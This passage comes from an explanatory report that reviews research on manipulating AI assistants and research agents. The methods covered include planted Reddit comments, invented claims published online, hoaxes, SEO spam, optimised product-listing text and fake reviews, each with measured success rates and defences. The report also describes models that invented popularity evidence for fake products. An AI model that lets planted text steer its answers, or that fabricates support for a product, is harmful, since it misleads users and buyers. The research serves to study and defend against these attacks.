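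The test is somewhat unfair to rewriting because every page started in the top ten, so at the reranking stage it could only stay there or drop out. The test could not detect a rewrite that lifted a page from fiftieth place to fifth. But there was room for improvement in the first 20 results and in citations, and the average fell there too. The test also favors rewriting in one way, because the collection contains only pages that Google had already returned for one of the questions.

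Some forms of rewriting helped. When the researchers changed only the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels, the share of pages in the first 20 rose from 58% to 71%, although the citation rate rose only from 50% to 52%. A method that took all the stages into account raised the citation rate to 58%, a relative gain of 16%, but its inventors had designed it after studying this system. Shopping was the only subject in which every standard method made citation less likely, so an antivirus maker would probably do worse by using them.

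### Adding a comment to a page that already ranks

A campaigner can avoid much of this problem by leaving a comment on someone else's page. A short comment barely changes the text of a long Reddit discussion, so the discussion should keep its place in the search results. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech simulated this tactic with the research agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Each topic had between 11 and 33 questions, most of them rewordings by GPT-5.1. Across all topics, 163 user-generated pages came up for at least two questions on the same topic with STORM, 54 with Co-STORM and 40 with OmniThink. One YouTube video came up in OmniThink's searches for all 11 questions about whether to buy a Roomba or a Dyson.

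The number of recurring pages depended heavily on the topic. STORM had 48 recurring pages for cancelling a Comcast internet service but only one for weight-loss supplements. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so a single comment on one of those pages could reach both. All three agents got their results from Google through the same service, which helps explain the overlap.

The researchers chose the page that had appeared most often in each cluster. Whenever that page appeared in the results, their program added about 13 words praising an invented business or product to the end of its snippet. If the page didn't appear, the program did nothing, so the agent still had to find the page by itself.

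Some of the resulting reports were persuasive. When asked about Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM named several real restaurants and then described an invented one, Sol Azteca, as "highly recommended". In another report, it made the invented dating app SilverPath its top choice.

With one altered page per cluster, Co-STORM never met the planted text in 394 of every 1,000 runs, and improving the wording could do nothing for those. Altering three pages per cluster raised both exposure and the rate of mention given exposure for all three agents:

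| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

Reports named the product in 22–37% of all runs, and in 38–51% of runs in which the agent had encountered the planted text. The paper's abstract makes the attack look more successful by stating that agents cited the planted content in 38–51% of reports after a change to a single page.

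The exposure figures may also be a little high, because the researchers chose each page for having come up often for these same questions. A campaigner would have to choose a page without knowing what people would ask.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a campaign across a whole subreddit (a Reddit community devoted to one subject), adding the text to any of its pages that the search returned. STORM then retrieved the text in 90.3% of runs and named the product in 51.4%. With OmniThink, the share of runs that retrieved the text rose to 86.4%, but only 20% of reports named the product, fewer than with a single page. The researchers don't explain this drop.

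### Length, format and the agent's design

The researchers tested different lengths of text on the Comcast questions. When the text was about eight words long, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it encountered the text, but named the invented cancellation service in only 15.4% of those reports. At about 21 words, it named the service every time. STORM's rate of naming the service rose from 42.9% to 88.9% over the same range, and longer texts brought no clear further gain. OmniThink's rate varied between 25% and 50% with no obvious pattern.

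These rates are imprecise. With a text of about 13 words, Co-STORM named the service in 72.2% of exposed reports in the length test but only 41.2% in the main experiment, though the topic and kind of attack were the same. Few reports were exposed, because the cluster has 33 questions and only some of the runs encountered the text. OmniThink's rates in the length test are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests about eight exposed reports at each length. The difference between texts of eight and 21 words is probably real for Co-STORM, but most of the smaller differences could be due to chance or to the wording of a particular text.

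In the next test, the agents received whole archived Reddit discussions instead of snippets. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three discussions per cluster. This planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Once exposed to it, Co-STORM named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the snippet test in which they altered one page, and conclude that full pages made little difference to Co-STORM and only a modest difference to the others. But the full-page test used three altered pages, so the three-page snippet test is a fairer comparison. The rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in that test, even though the planted text was ten times as long. The surrounding discussion seems to dilute a planted comment, but far less than the comment's tiny share of the text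 would suggest.

Much of the difference between the agents comes from how they select text. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its store of knowledge, and it cited the altered page in every exposed run. STORM gathers material from three points of view, and a passage left out under one may be used under another. OmniThink, which discards all but the best-matching pieces, was the hardest to influence in most of the tests. But its filter checks whether text is relevant, not whether it is true, and the planted text often got through because the researchers wrote it to fit the topic.

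### Invented restaurants and invented cryptocurrencies

The topic made a large difference too. These are the shares of exposed reports that named the invented product, with one altered page per cluster:

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
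| Antivirus software | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposure |

All three agents named the invented restaurants more often than the invented cryptocurrency, BananaCoin. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of an unknown currency than of an unknown roadside service. That seems plausible, because many of a city's restaurants are missing from a model's training data, while a currency worth investing in would normally appear there. But with only 11 restaurant questions for each city and 22 about cryptocurrency, the exact percentages are unreliable.

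The low rates in the last row are probably due to irrelevance rather than scepticism. Someone who asks whether a Roomba or a Dyson is better has already narrowed the choice to two products, so a third doesn't help answer the question. This fits what Wan and colleagues found about relevance. An unknown antivirus program would presumably have a better chance with "Which antivirus should I buy?" than with a question comparing two named brands.

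After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers by posting there. In response, Zhang and colleagues collected the 460 questions for their supplement test from posts in such communities, concentrating on substances with little or no good evidence behind them. They ran the questions through Co-STORM and added a sentence recommending a nonexistent substance to a Reddit snippet.

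The overall mention rate was only 10% because the agents seldom encountered the planted text. They still encountered it more often than in the main experiment, where they almost never did on questions about supplements for muscle building or weight loss. Many other pages cover those popular subjects, whereas an obscure peptide may be close to a data void. The researchers' choice of questions may also have increased exposure, since a search based on a Reddit post is quite likely to lead back to Reddit.

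A mention isn't always a recommendation, either. In the example printed in the paper, some people disappointed with the original substance had switched to the invented one, according to the report. A reader could take that as a tip, but it is much weaker than making SilverPath the top choice, and both count equally in the mention rate.

### Would this work on a commercial assistant?

In the snippet tests, the program always put the planted words into the snippet, but a real search engine could easily pick another part of the page. Zhang and colleagues call their placement at the end of the text conservative, which is true for full pages but not for snippets. Co-STORM's overall rate of 30.7% is therefore closer to an upper limit for one comment than to a forecast, at least for an agent that reads only snippets.

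The simulation also has no moderators. On the real Reddit, someone might delete the comment before a search engine indexed it, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long such comments stay up. But moderation can fail badly, and they give the example of a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, to write their reports. A stronger model might be less likely to trust a product that only one Reddit comment recommends, or it might be better at finding and using such an obscure detail. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with another model, so we don't know which. The results of Schuster and colleagues suggest that a preference for institutional sources might protect a model from one planted comment but not from the same claim on several pages.

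Google's AI Overviews once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. This shows that commercial systems can repeat a Reddit comment, but not how often a deliberate attempt to plant one would succeed.

Judging by their citations, Gemini Deep Research could plausibly encounter planted text, while OpenAI Deep Research is much less likely to. How readily either system would repeat such text is unknown. Zhang and colleagues couldn't alter the search results on the companies' servers, and they considered the only alternative, publishing false recommendations on the open web, unethical.

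## Live tests that publish invented claims on the web

In a live test, researchers publish an invented claim on the web, put questions to public assistants and look for the claim in the answers. This includes stages that outsiders can't see and that simulations leave out. Before a post can affect an answer, it has to pass the publishing site's review, enter a search index and outrank other pages that match the assistant's queries. However, researchers give up control over the conditions and have to put false statements where other people can read them.

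Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests in April 2026, on the ten assistants whose citations they had mapped a month earlier.

### Tracing an answer back to a post

Answers change from day to day for many reasons, so the researchers needed a way to recognise their own material in them. They marked every article with invented names, phrases or numbers distinctive enough to trace. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which a nonexistent institute had supposedly shown to reduce bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. If an assistant connects the protocol with that figure, the claim almost certainly came from the researchers' articles.

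This reasoning works only if the claim was absent beforehand. Before publishing, the team asked all ten assistants about each invented topic and calculated a score:

*prior presence = assistants that gave a substantive answer ÷ assistants asked*

An answer counted as substantive if it contained at least one specific factual claim about the topic. The score had to be below 0.05. With ten assistants, the lowest score above zero is 0.1, so in practice a topic qualified only if no assistant gave a substantive answer. For topics that people had already written about, the team instead checked for the markers and also searched the web for them.

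The researchers then measured the citation rate and the marker rate, which is the share of answers containing at least one marker. A marker counts whether or not the assistant endorses it, so an answer that mentioned the 94.7% figure but called it unconfirmed would still count.

### A protocol, a debate and a keyboard

In the first experiment, the team wrote about three topics: the protocol, an invented keyboard said to reduce wrist pressure by 62.3%, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles on the debate contained an invented statistic that AI tools already complete 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers.

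The team published one article per topic on each of nine platforms, including Baijiahao, YouTube and Medium, for a total of 27. For a week, it asked every assistant five questions a day about each topic and collected 1,004 of a possible 1,050 answers. Of the 1,004, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

The paper also gives much higher rates, which count an assistant's answers on a topic only from the day it first cited one of the articles:

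| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Citation rate, whole week | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | about 38% | 63% | 32% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36% | 5% |

The whole-week figures in the table are estimates that assume the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics.

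Both ways of counting use the same 176 citing answers, but the second divides them by 375 instead of 1,004 because it leaves out the assistants that never cited an article and the days before the others first did. Yuanbao, for example, cited the protocol in 100% of its answers after first citation, but there were only five of them. It seems to have found the articles only on the last day, so its rate for the whole week was about 14%. The rates after first citation are also slightly inflated because the count always starts on a day with at least one success. They reflect reasonably well what users see once an assistant has found a page, but they overstate what a new post is likely to achieve in its first week.

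Assistants sometimes cited an article without repeating its claims. After first citation, Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 37% of its answers but never reproduced a marker, whereas 66% of Doubao's answers contained one. Qwen produced 20 of the 31 answers that cited the keyboard articles but reproduced a marker only once, so at most one of those 20 answers can have drawn much on the articles' distinctive claims.

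DeepSeek cited nothing in this experiment or its replication. Its citations were the most widely spread in the earlier map, so it could easily have missed posts on nine platforms. The result may therefore have little to do with careful checking.

### Ten more invented topics

To test whether the protocol result held for other topics, Liu and colleagues invented ten more, including a snack shop, a television show and a late-night soymilk stall. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and the Chinese programming site CSDN, then asked every assistant three questions per topic each day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker.

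Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one answer. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the assistants apparently misread or rewrote. The most successful topic was a photography project, cited by eight assistants and in 58% of the answers about it.

The citation rate is close to the estimate for the protocol. It is higher than the 17.5% in the first experiment mainly because all ten topics were invented, while the first experiment also included the debate and the keyboard, which did badly. The conditions were also favourable because the team chose the three publishing platforms that had worked best in the first experiment.

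The paper's confidence interval for the citation rate, 30.4% to 34.4%, looks too narrow. It treats the 2,100 answers as independent, but they come from 30 questions that the team repeated every day. The rates for the ten individual topics ranged from 0% to 58%, which is a better guide to what the rate might be for a new topic.

### Choosing a site, adding posts and deleting them

Liu and colleagues next tested whether it matters where a post appears. They wrote a pair of articles about each of five real but little-known travel destinations. They published one article in each pair on a site the assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer.

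The team then kept adding posts on the less favoured sites. In the best case, one site became visible after 20 posts. In the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citation within a week. The researchers don't present these figures as a general estimate of how many posts make up for a less favoured site, because the destinations and sites differed from pair to pair. They describe the articles' stances as counterbalanced, yet the appendix lists the more favourable description of the destination under the favoured site in all five pairs. The assistants may therefore have been responding partly to tone, though tone alone would hardly explain why 40 posts had no effect.

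Posting more on a favoured site had a weaker effect than one might expect. The team invented six pieces of equipment, such as a powered backpack and a cooled bodysuit, and published a different number of articles about each on Sohu:

| Articles published | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations across ten assistants | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Publishing 20 times as many articles brought 5.3 times as many citations, and more than a third of the increase came with the second article. Because one answer can cite several articles, the number of answers affected may have grown even more slowly. Grok's citations rose with each increase in the number of articles, while ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of them. Each article count was tested with a different product, so some of the differences may come from the products' names or from how long the articles had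 been online.

Assistants kept citing some of the articles after the team deleted them. The team asked about the 27 original articles every day for 15 days and deleted them all after day 11. Doubao, which had cited the protocol articles on the first day, was still citing them on days 12 to 15. Citations of the articles on programmers had stopped by day 12, but Yuanbao and Doubao cited the deleted keyboard articles. The assistants were probably using stored copies or an outdated index. The questions ended four days after the deletion, so the experiment doesn't show how long such citations last.

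### The hot-dog-eating champion

A much smaller test attracted far more attention. In early 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, ahead of some real reporters who had agreed to take part and others he had made up. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist.

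Germain said on Scientific American's podcast, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews both used nearly the same words as the article. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the ranking, but it may not have found the page.

Germain used his own site, as did the unsuccessful test with 40 WordPress posts. He says his site doesn't get much traffic, but search engines may still have given more weight to an established journalist's site than to one set up for an experiment. There were also no other pages on his subject, whereas even an obscure travel destination has some.

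Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, a Google spokesperson told the BBC that AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". Even if this is true on average, the remaining 1% could be concentrated in obscure questions like Germain's. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the new wording on AI in Google's spam policies to the BBC's investigation.

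The assistants later stopped presenting the title as fact. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, it answered that no prominent ones were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT made up a hypothetical ranking of famous technology reporters. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's title but said it came from a misleading or humorous source.

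The companies may have corrected these answers, or news coverage of the hoax may have corrected them by giving the assistants better sources. A second hoax, Germain's article about invented traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, suggests that the companies hadn't fixed the underlying weakness. During the podcast interview, after the BBC story had come out, the host searched Google for the subject and got an AI Overview praising a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

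A similar test by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider failed. She published an article saying she had won a later contest, but the assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, debunking a claim can help keep it in assistants' answers, at least for a while. His test shows that one page can be enough to get a false claim into an answer, but not how often this works, and failures like Notopoulos's are less likely to make the news.

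### Why the test of spam sites looked so reassuring

An earlier test by some of the same Fudan researchers seems to suggest the opposite. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that nine AI search systems blocked 99.78% of black-hat SEO attempts, which try to raise a page's ranking by breaking a search engine's rules.

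The team searched Google for 11,800 keywords and saved the first 50 results for each. From these it selected 1,000 pairs of a keyword and a spam page, covering five spam techniques, including keyword stuffing and cloaking, in which a site gives a search engine's crawler a different page from the one people see. It then entered each keyword into every system three times and checked whether the system cited the spam page.

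On average, the systems didn't search at all in 15.7% of cases. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When it did come up, they left it out of the final references 85.2% of the time. The share of spam pages that got through is therefore:

*0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 = 0.0022, or about 0.22%*

Nearly all of the protection comes from the middle factor, which counts a page as "blocked" if Google returned it for a keyword but another system's search did not. The term overstates the protection, because the assistants' sources overlap so little with Google's that many honest pages would have failed the same test. The study gives no comparison figure for honest pages.

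Two other findings support this reading. When the researchers entered the assistants' rewritten queries into Google, 98% of them no longer brought up the spam page. The pages had ranked only for one exact wording, even on the search engine they were designed for. ChatGPT stopped 76% of the attempts by not searching. In about seven out of ten of those cases, it had treated the bare keyword as a statement that required no search. It would be less likely to treat a real user's question that way.

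Many of the spam pages promoted something illegal, which is an obvious reason for a model to leave them out but doesn't apply to a soymilk stall. The systems also ran on models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

The conclusions differ because the tests gave the assistants different material. Chen, Hong and colleagues used low-quality sites built to rank for particular keywords, while Liu and colleagues put harmless articles on sites the assistants already favoured and asked about exactly what was in them. Chen, Hong and colleagues anticipated this second approach. They found that most of the systems preferred well-known domains more strongly than Google did, and warned that this could help anyone who plants material on a reputable site.

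In a second experiment, Chen, Hong and colleagues built 450 websites for invented brands, using nine styles of page, and asked the assistants for recommendations. Pages with shorter blocks of text made up 28% of the test sites that Perplexity retrieved, compared with 7% for plain pages. But the researchers had told the assistants to search only the domain that hosted the test sites, so the sites competed only with one another. The percentages are each style's share of all successes, so they don't show how often a style succeeded. For Perplexity's final answers, the shares are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests as few as eight successes. The OpenAI and Gemini models refused to open the sites.

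Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) had already used planted text to change the recommendations of two live search engines, Bing and Perplexity, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization*. Their pages included misleading claims as well as hidden instructions. Like most of the simulations, though, their work starts from pages that the model can see, so it provides little evidence about whether a search engine would find a new page.

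### When other pages can answer the question

The successful tests may not show how well real campaigns work, because nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol or hot-dog-eating journalists. An assistant that searches for either one finds the planted pages or nothing, while real campaigns usually have to compete with other pages.

Liu and colleagues reply that their articles on junior programmers were cited too, although that subject was already widely discussed. Of the roughly 335 answers collected on that topic during the week, however, only 16 cited the articles and only three contained a marker. An ordinary publisher could get a page cited on a widely discussed subject, but could rarely get its claims into the answer.

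The keyboard makes the objection more precise, because it was as new to the web as the protocol, yet its markers appeared in only four answers after first citation. The questions about it dealt with who it would suit, how it compared and whether to buy it, so pages about real keyboards could presumably help answer them. How often the markers appear seems to depend on how many other pages can answer the question, rather than on whether the product is invented. This remains a guess, since there was only one topic of each kind, and the researchers point out that novelty, competition and the type of question all changed together.

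If the guess is right, a dishonest antivirus maker would gain little from publishing a few articles on which program to buy, because that question is already crowded. The articles could work in a data void, such as the question of whether the company's own new program is safe. Buyers care about that too, so the problem is real even if the tests' success doesn't carry over to popular subjects.

The debate result may also understate what a determined campaign can do. The team published nine articles on the subject and used no paid engagement or automated accounts. A professional can post more articles and use established accounts. A promoter the researchers hired for $14 got invented claims about a scientific technique into a Doubao answer within an hour, though that topic also had no competition. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably steer an arbitrary answer or recommendation,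 and nothing in their data suggests it.

### Publishing falsehoods for research

The testers tried to limit the harm in different ways. Germain picked a trivial subject because he decided that calling himself the best technology reporter might be unethical. Chen, Hong and colleagues labelled all 450 sites "For Testing Purposes Only", took them down afterwards and asked Google and Bing to remove them from their indexes. They also restricted their tests to a single domain, which kept the fake brands out of ordinary answers but removed the competition that makes a live test useful.

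Liu and colleagues excluded health advice, finance, politics and public safety, and avoided impersonating real people. They deleted the posts under their control within four weeks of each phase, but could only ask for the removal of those the promoter had published. They reported their findings to all ten companies, and six replied that they would take them into account.

The travel articles are harder to defend. In the ethics section, the researchers say they avoided safety and medical claims, but the appendix lists markers about oil pollution above a health threshold, toxic gas and water unfit for swimming, all attached to real places. The paper withholds the places' names, but people who came across the articles while they were online could see them. The researchers chose these places because little else had been written about them, so a traveller or a local guesthouse owner would have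 had trouble finding a page that contradicted the claims.

Deletion is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as the team's own experiment showed. The researchers say they later questioned all ten assistants again to look for leftover claims, but they don't report the results in the ethics section.

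## Experiments with product listings and customer reviews

The live tests worked best on subjects that nobody else had written about. Shopping questions are harder to influence because many products compete for a place in the answer. But sellers have an advantage, because an assistant that compares products has to rely partly on their descriptions.

### What a shopping answer is made from

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical shopping assistant as working in two steps. A search picks a few products from a shop's catalogue, then a language model ranks them and writes the recommendation. In one of the paper's test questions, a shopper wants a toaster that won't ruin the toast or eject it onto the floor. The model gets ten listings, including a DeLonghi rated 3.8 stars and a Smeg rated 4.4, and has to identify which would suit this shopper.

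The seller writes a product listing's title, description and list of features. Customers supply the star rating and reviews. The shop may add an AI-written summary of the reviews, as Amazon has done since August 2023. Assistants that search the wider web also read manufacturers' sites, buying guides and comparison articles.

Sellers can rewrite their own text at any time, but they can change the rating or the summary only by getting more reviews, honestly or dishonestly. A rival can't edit the listing but could post bad reviews, though this seems to be rare on Amazon. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, attribute this to the high price of fake reviews and the large number of sellers. A seller who pays to damage one competitor among hundreds mostly helps the others.

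### Moving a product up the list

Two teams showed in 2024 that text on a page could change which product a model recommends. Kumar and Lakkaraju computed a string of text that, when added to a product's page, made a model more likely to recommend that product. They needed access to the model's internals, which sellers don't have for most commercial assistants. Nestaas and colleagues changed the recommendations of Bing and Perplexity without such access. They pointed out that every seller has a reason to try this, even though the answers get worse for everyone if all sellers do.

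In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE on a much larger scale. They searched Amazon for 200 products in each of 15 categories and kept the first ten results for each product. They then asked a model to rank each set of ten listings, and tried to promote the product Amazon had listed last.

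Without any added text, the last product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. The researchers describe this with a simple equation:

*log (chance of first place) = relevance of the product's text − λ × position in the list + constant*

Because λ is positive, each step down the list multiplies a product's chance by the same fraction. If λ were 0.5, a product in tenth place would have about 1% of the chance of an equally relevant product in first place. A seller who can't change a product's position can try to make up for a low one with the text.

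The team added three types of text. The first was a short string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. The second was an argument for choosing the product over its rivals, and the third presented such an argument as the experience of a customer who had bought it. These are the shares of home and kitchen products that went from last place to first:

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
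|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| String | 33% | 31% | 34% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 81% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77% |
| Review | 79% | 83.5% | 82% | 78.5% |

Across all categories and models, the most effective type of text put the last product first in 80.3% of cases, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The set-up favoured the attacker. For the reasoning and review types, a program with access to the buyer's question and the rival listings wrote the text, checked where the model ranked the product, and revised the text until the ranking was close to the desired one. A real seller has to write one description without knowing what buyers will ask.

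Real sellers may also face rivals who use the same trick. When the researchers gave each of three competing products a different type of text, GPT-4o ranked the product with review text first in about 74% of cases if that product was listed first. If it was listed third, the rate was 58% or 26.5%, depending on the order of the other two. The researchers call review text "robust to order", but these figures hardly support that claim.

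### What sellers gain when they don't know the question

Bagga and colleagues tested a more realistic situation for the seller. They turned posts from a Reddit community about durable products into 13,746 shopping questions and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the questions, they picked one of the ten listings at random and had a language model rewrite it without seeing the question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten products before and after the rewrite.

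The gains were small. When the researchers asked for a description that a language model would rank higher, rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude moved the product up by just under 0.6 of a place on average. Rewrites by GPT-4o mini moved it down by 0.36. Most of the 15 writing styles they tried lowered the product's ranking. Advertising language moved a product down by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model, and turning the description into a short story moved it down by more than four. Even after an automated process improved the instructions for each style, the largest average gain was 0.67 of a place.

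These results probably differ from CORE's mainly because CORE had access to the buyer's question and the nine rival products, so it could write text that answered that question and argued against those rivals. Its products also started at the bottom, where they had the most room to rise. Its added text didn't have to be true, whereas Bagga and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep to the facts.

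The researchers also tested 14 dishonest kinds of rewriting, including invented testimonials, ratings and awards. The ranking models were told to mark down manipulative descriptions and list any questionable products. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the dishonest rewrites, which generally lost places. With GPT-5, for example, products described in extreme superlatives fell 4.14 places. When an automated process revised the rewriting instructions to escape detection, the text became sober and factual in style. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the rewrites in the superlatives category, and with GPT-5 these products gained about half a place.

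Bagga and colleagues conclude that the models reward better content rather than manipulation, at least with this instruction. That may be too generous, because the models could judge how a description read and whether it fitted the rest of the listing, but they couldn't check most of its claims, and a false statement about a toaster's warranty can sound as sober as a true one.

### When the promoted product is wrong for the buyer

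A product can move up the list without harming the buyer. If a toaster suits the buyer as well as the one it overtakes, only the rival seller loses, and a clearer description may even help the buyer find a better product. CORE's success rate measures only a product's position, and Bagga and colleagues say that a higher rank doesn't establish that buyers are better off.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, set out to measure harm to the buyer. They wrote 600 shopping questions about six kinds of product, such as baby monitors, office chairs and cabin backpacks. ChatGPT's shopping research tool supplied the candidate products and the pages about them. GPT-5.5 then split each question into hard requirements and softer preferences, and the researchers scored every product:

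*usefulness = α × share of requirements met + (1 − α) × fit with preferences − penalties*

The penalties cover problems such as missing evidence and safety or privacy concerns. The reference ranking places products that meet every requirement first and sorts each group by score.

For each question, the researchers chose three products that weren't among the best matches and tried to promote them one at a time. They rewrote only one source about the product, as if its seller controlled that source, and left everything else truthful. As a control, they used a truthful text with the same layout that kept the product's main drawback. Here are the average results for the eight most realistic kinds of manipulation:

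| Model | Target in top three: truthful text | Target in top three: manipulated text | Top choice breaks a requirement: truthful text | Top choice breaks a requirement: manipulated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

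In most cases, one dishonest source was enough to make the models recommend an inferior product. But even when every source was truthful, the models' top recommendation often failed to meet one of the buyer's requirements, so manipulation does not cause all of the harm.

The promoted product seems to have taken first place while the better products mostly stayed in Gemma's top three. The top three included at least one of the best matches in 67.9% of manipulated cases, compared with 71.2% in the control. A buyer who chose the first recommendation would usually get something that failed a requirement, but would still have a good chance of finding a suitable product by comparing all three. The main results don't separate unsafe products from unsuitable ones, so they don't show how often a model would recommend a dangerous baby monitor.

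The manipulation worked without giving the model instructions. With Gemma, a comparison article that left out the product's drawback got the product into the top three 84% of the time, compared with 76.3% for text addressed to AI systems. The product reached the top three in 92.8% of cases when Gemma's answer didn't mention the drawback, and in 58.6% even when the answer did mention it.

A general warning to require clear support for important claims reduced Gemma's rate from 79.6% to 64.5%. Making the model check claims against the other sources before ranking worked better, reducing the rate to 49.9% for Gemma and from 78.3% to 39.1% for Qwen. Asking Qwen to justify its choices raised its rate to 85.8%.

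These results look much worse than those of Bagga and colleagues, whose models also had a warning. Many of the dishonest rewrites in the earlier study were conspicuous, whereas the SafeGEO texts made plausible claims about what the buyer had asked for. As with CORE, the attacker had the advantage of knowing the question, but sellers can often guess common requirements. For example, makers of cabin backpacks know that buyers will ask whether the bag meets airline size limits.

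A product that doesn't exist may be harder to promote. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved web pages about 225 real products and rewrote them to describe fake ones. A single altered page led the most susceptible of 12 models to recommend the fake in up to 27% of cases. Replacing all of the top three pages raised the rate to as much as 73.8%. The single-page figure may be lower than SafeGEO's because the SafeGEO products were already on the shortlist the model had to rank. Models were easier to fool about products they didn't know well. Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models, and they often invented evidence of a fake product's popularity to justify recommending it.

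### Fake reviews and the summaries made from them

In all these experiments, the manipulated text is a listing or another page about the product. Fake customer reviews work differently, because a shop usually combines many reviews before a buyer sees the result.

According to Zhai and Ching, Amazon's summariser first finds keywords that many reviews mention, such as "durability". It then rates each review's comments on a keyword as positive or negative and works out an overall verdict. A small language model writes a paragraph from the results. Reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords have no influence on this paragraph, whereas every review counts equally towards the star average.

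Zhai and Ching argue that this gives fake reviews extra weight. Fake reviewers tend to praise the same general merits, so their reviews are more likely to contain the keywords than those of genuine customers, who write about their own varied experiences. They also found that fake reviews on Amazon were longer than authentic ones, and more positive even at the same star rating.

The researchers compared products that probably had many fake reviews with products that probably had few, such as those Amazon sells itself, and didn't plant any reviews themselves. The products with more suspected fake reviews had more positive summaries, even after the researchers accounted for star ratings and product category. The difference disappeared among expensive products, which supports the researchers' explanation that fake reviews caused it. Sellers usually refund the people who write fake reviews, and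 this costs more when the product is expensive.

Buyers may have responded to the bias. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of its own products fell by about 10% relative to others, while those of likely manipulated products rose by about 20%. Other changes in the market could have contributed. The researchers also can't say how many fake reviews it takes to change a summary, because they used indirect signs of manipulation.

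AI summaries can mislead even when none of the reviews are fake. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that language models changed the framing or sentiment of the original text in 26% of summaries, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. They then showed 70 people either product reviews or AI summaries of them. People were far more likely to want a product after reading the summary, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. But the researchers had looked for extreme examples, such as negative reviews that a model had made positive, so a typical summary probably has a smaller effect.

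### Telling real reviews from invented ones

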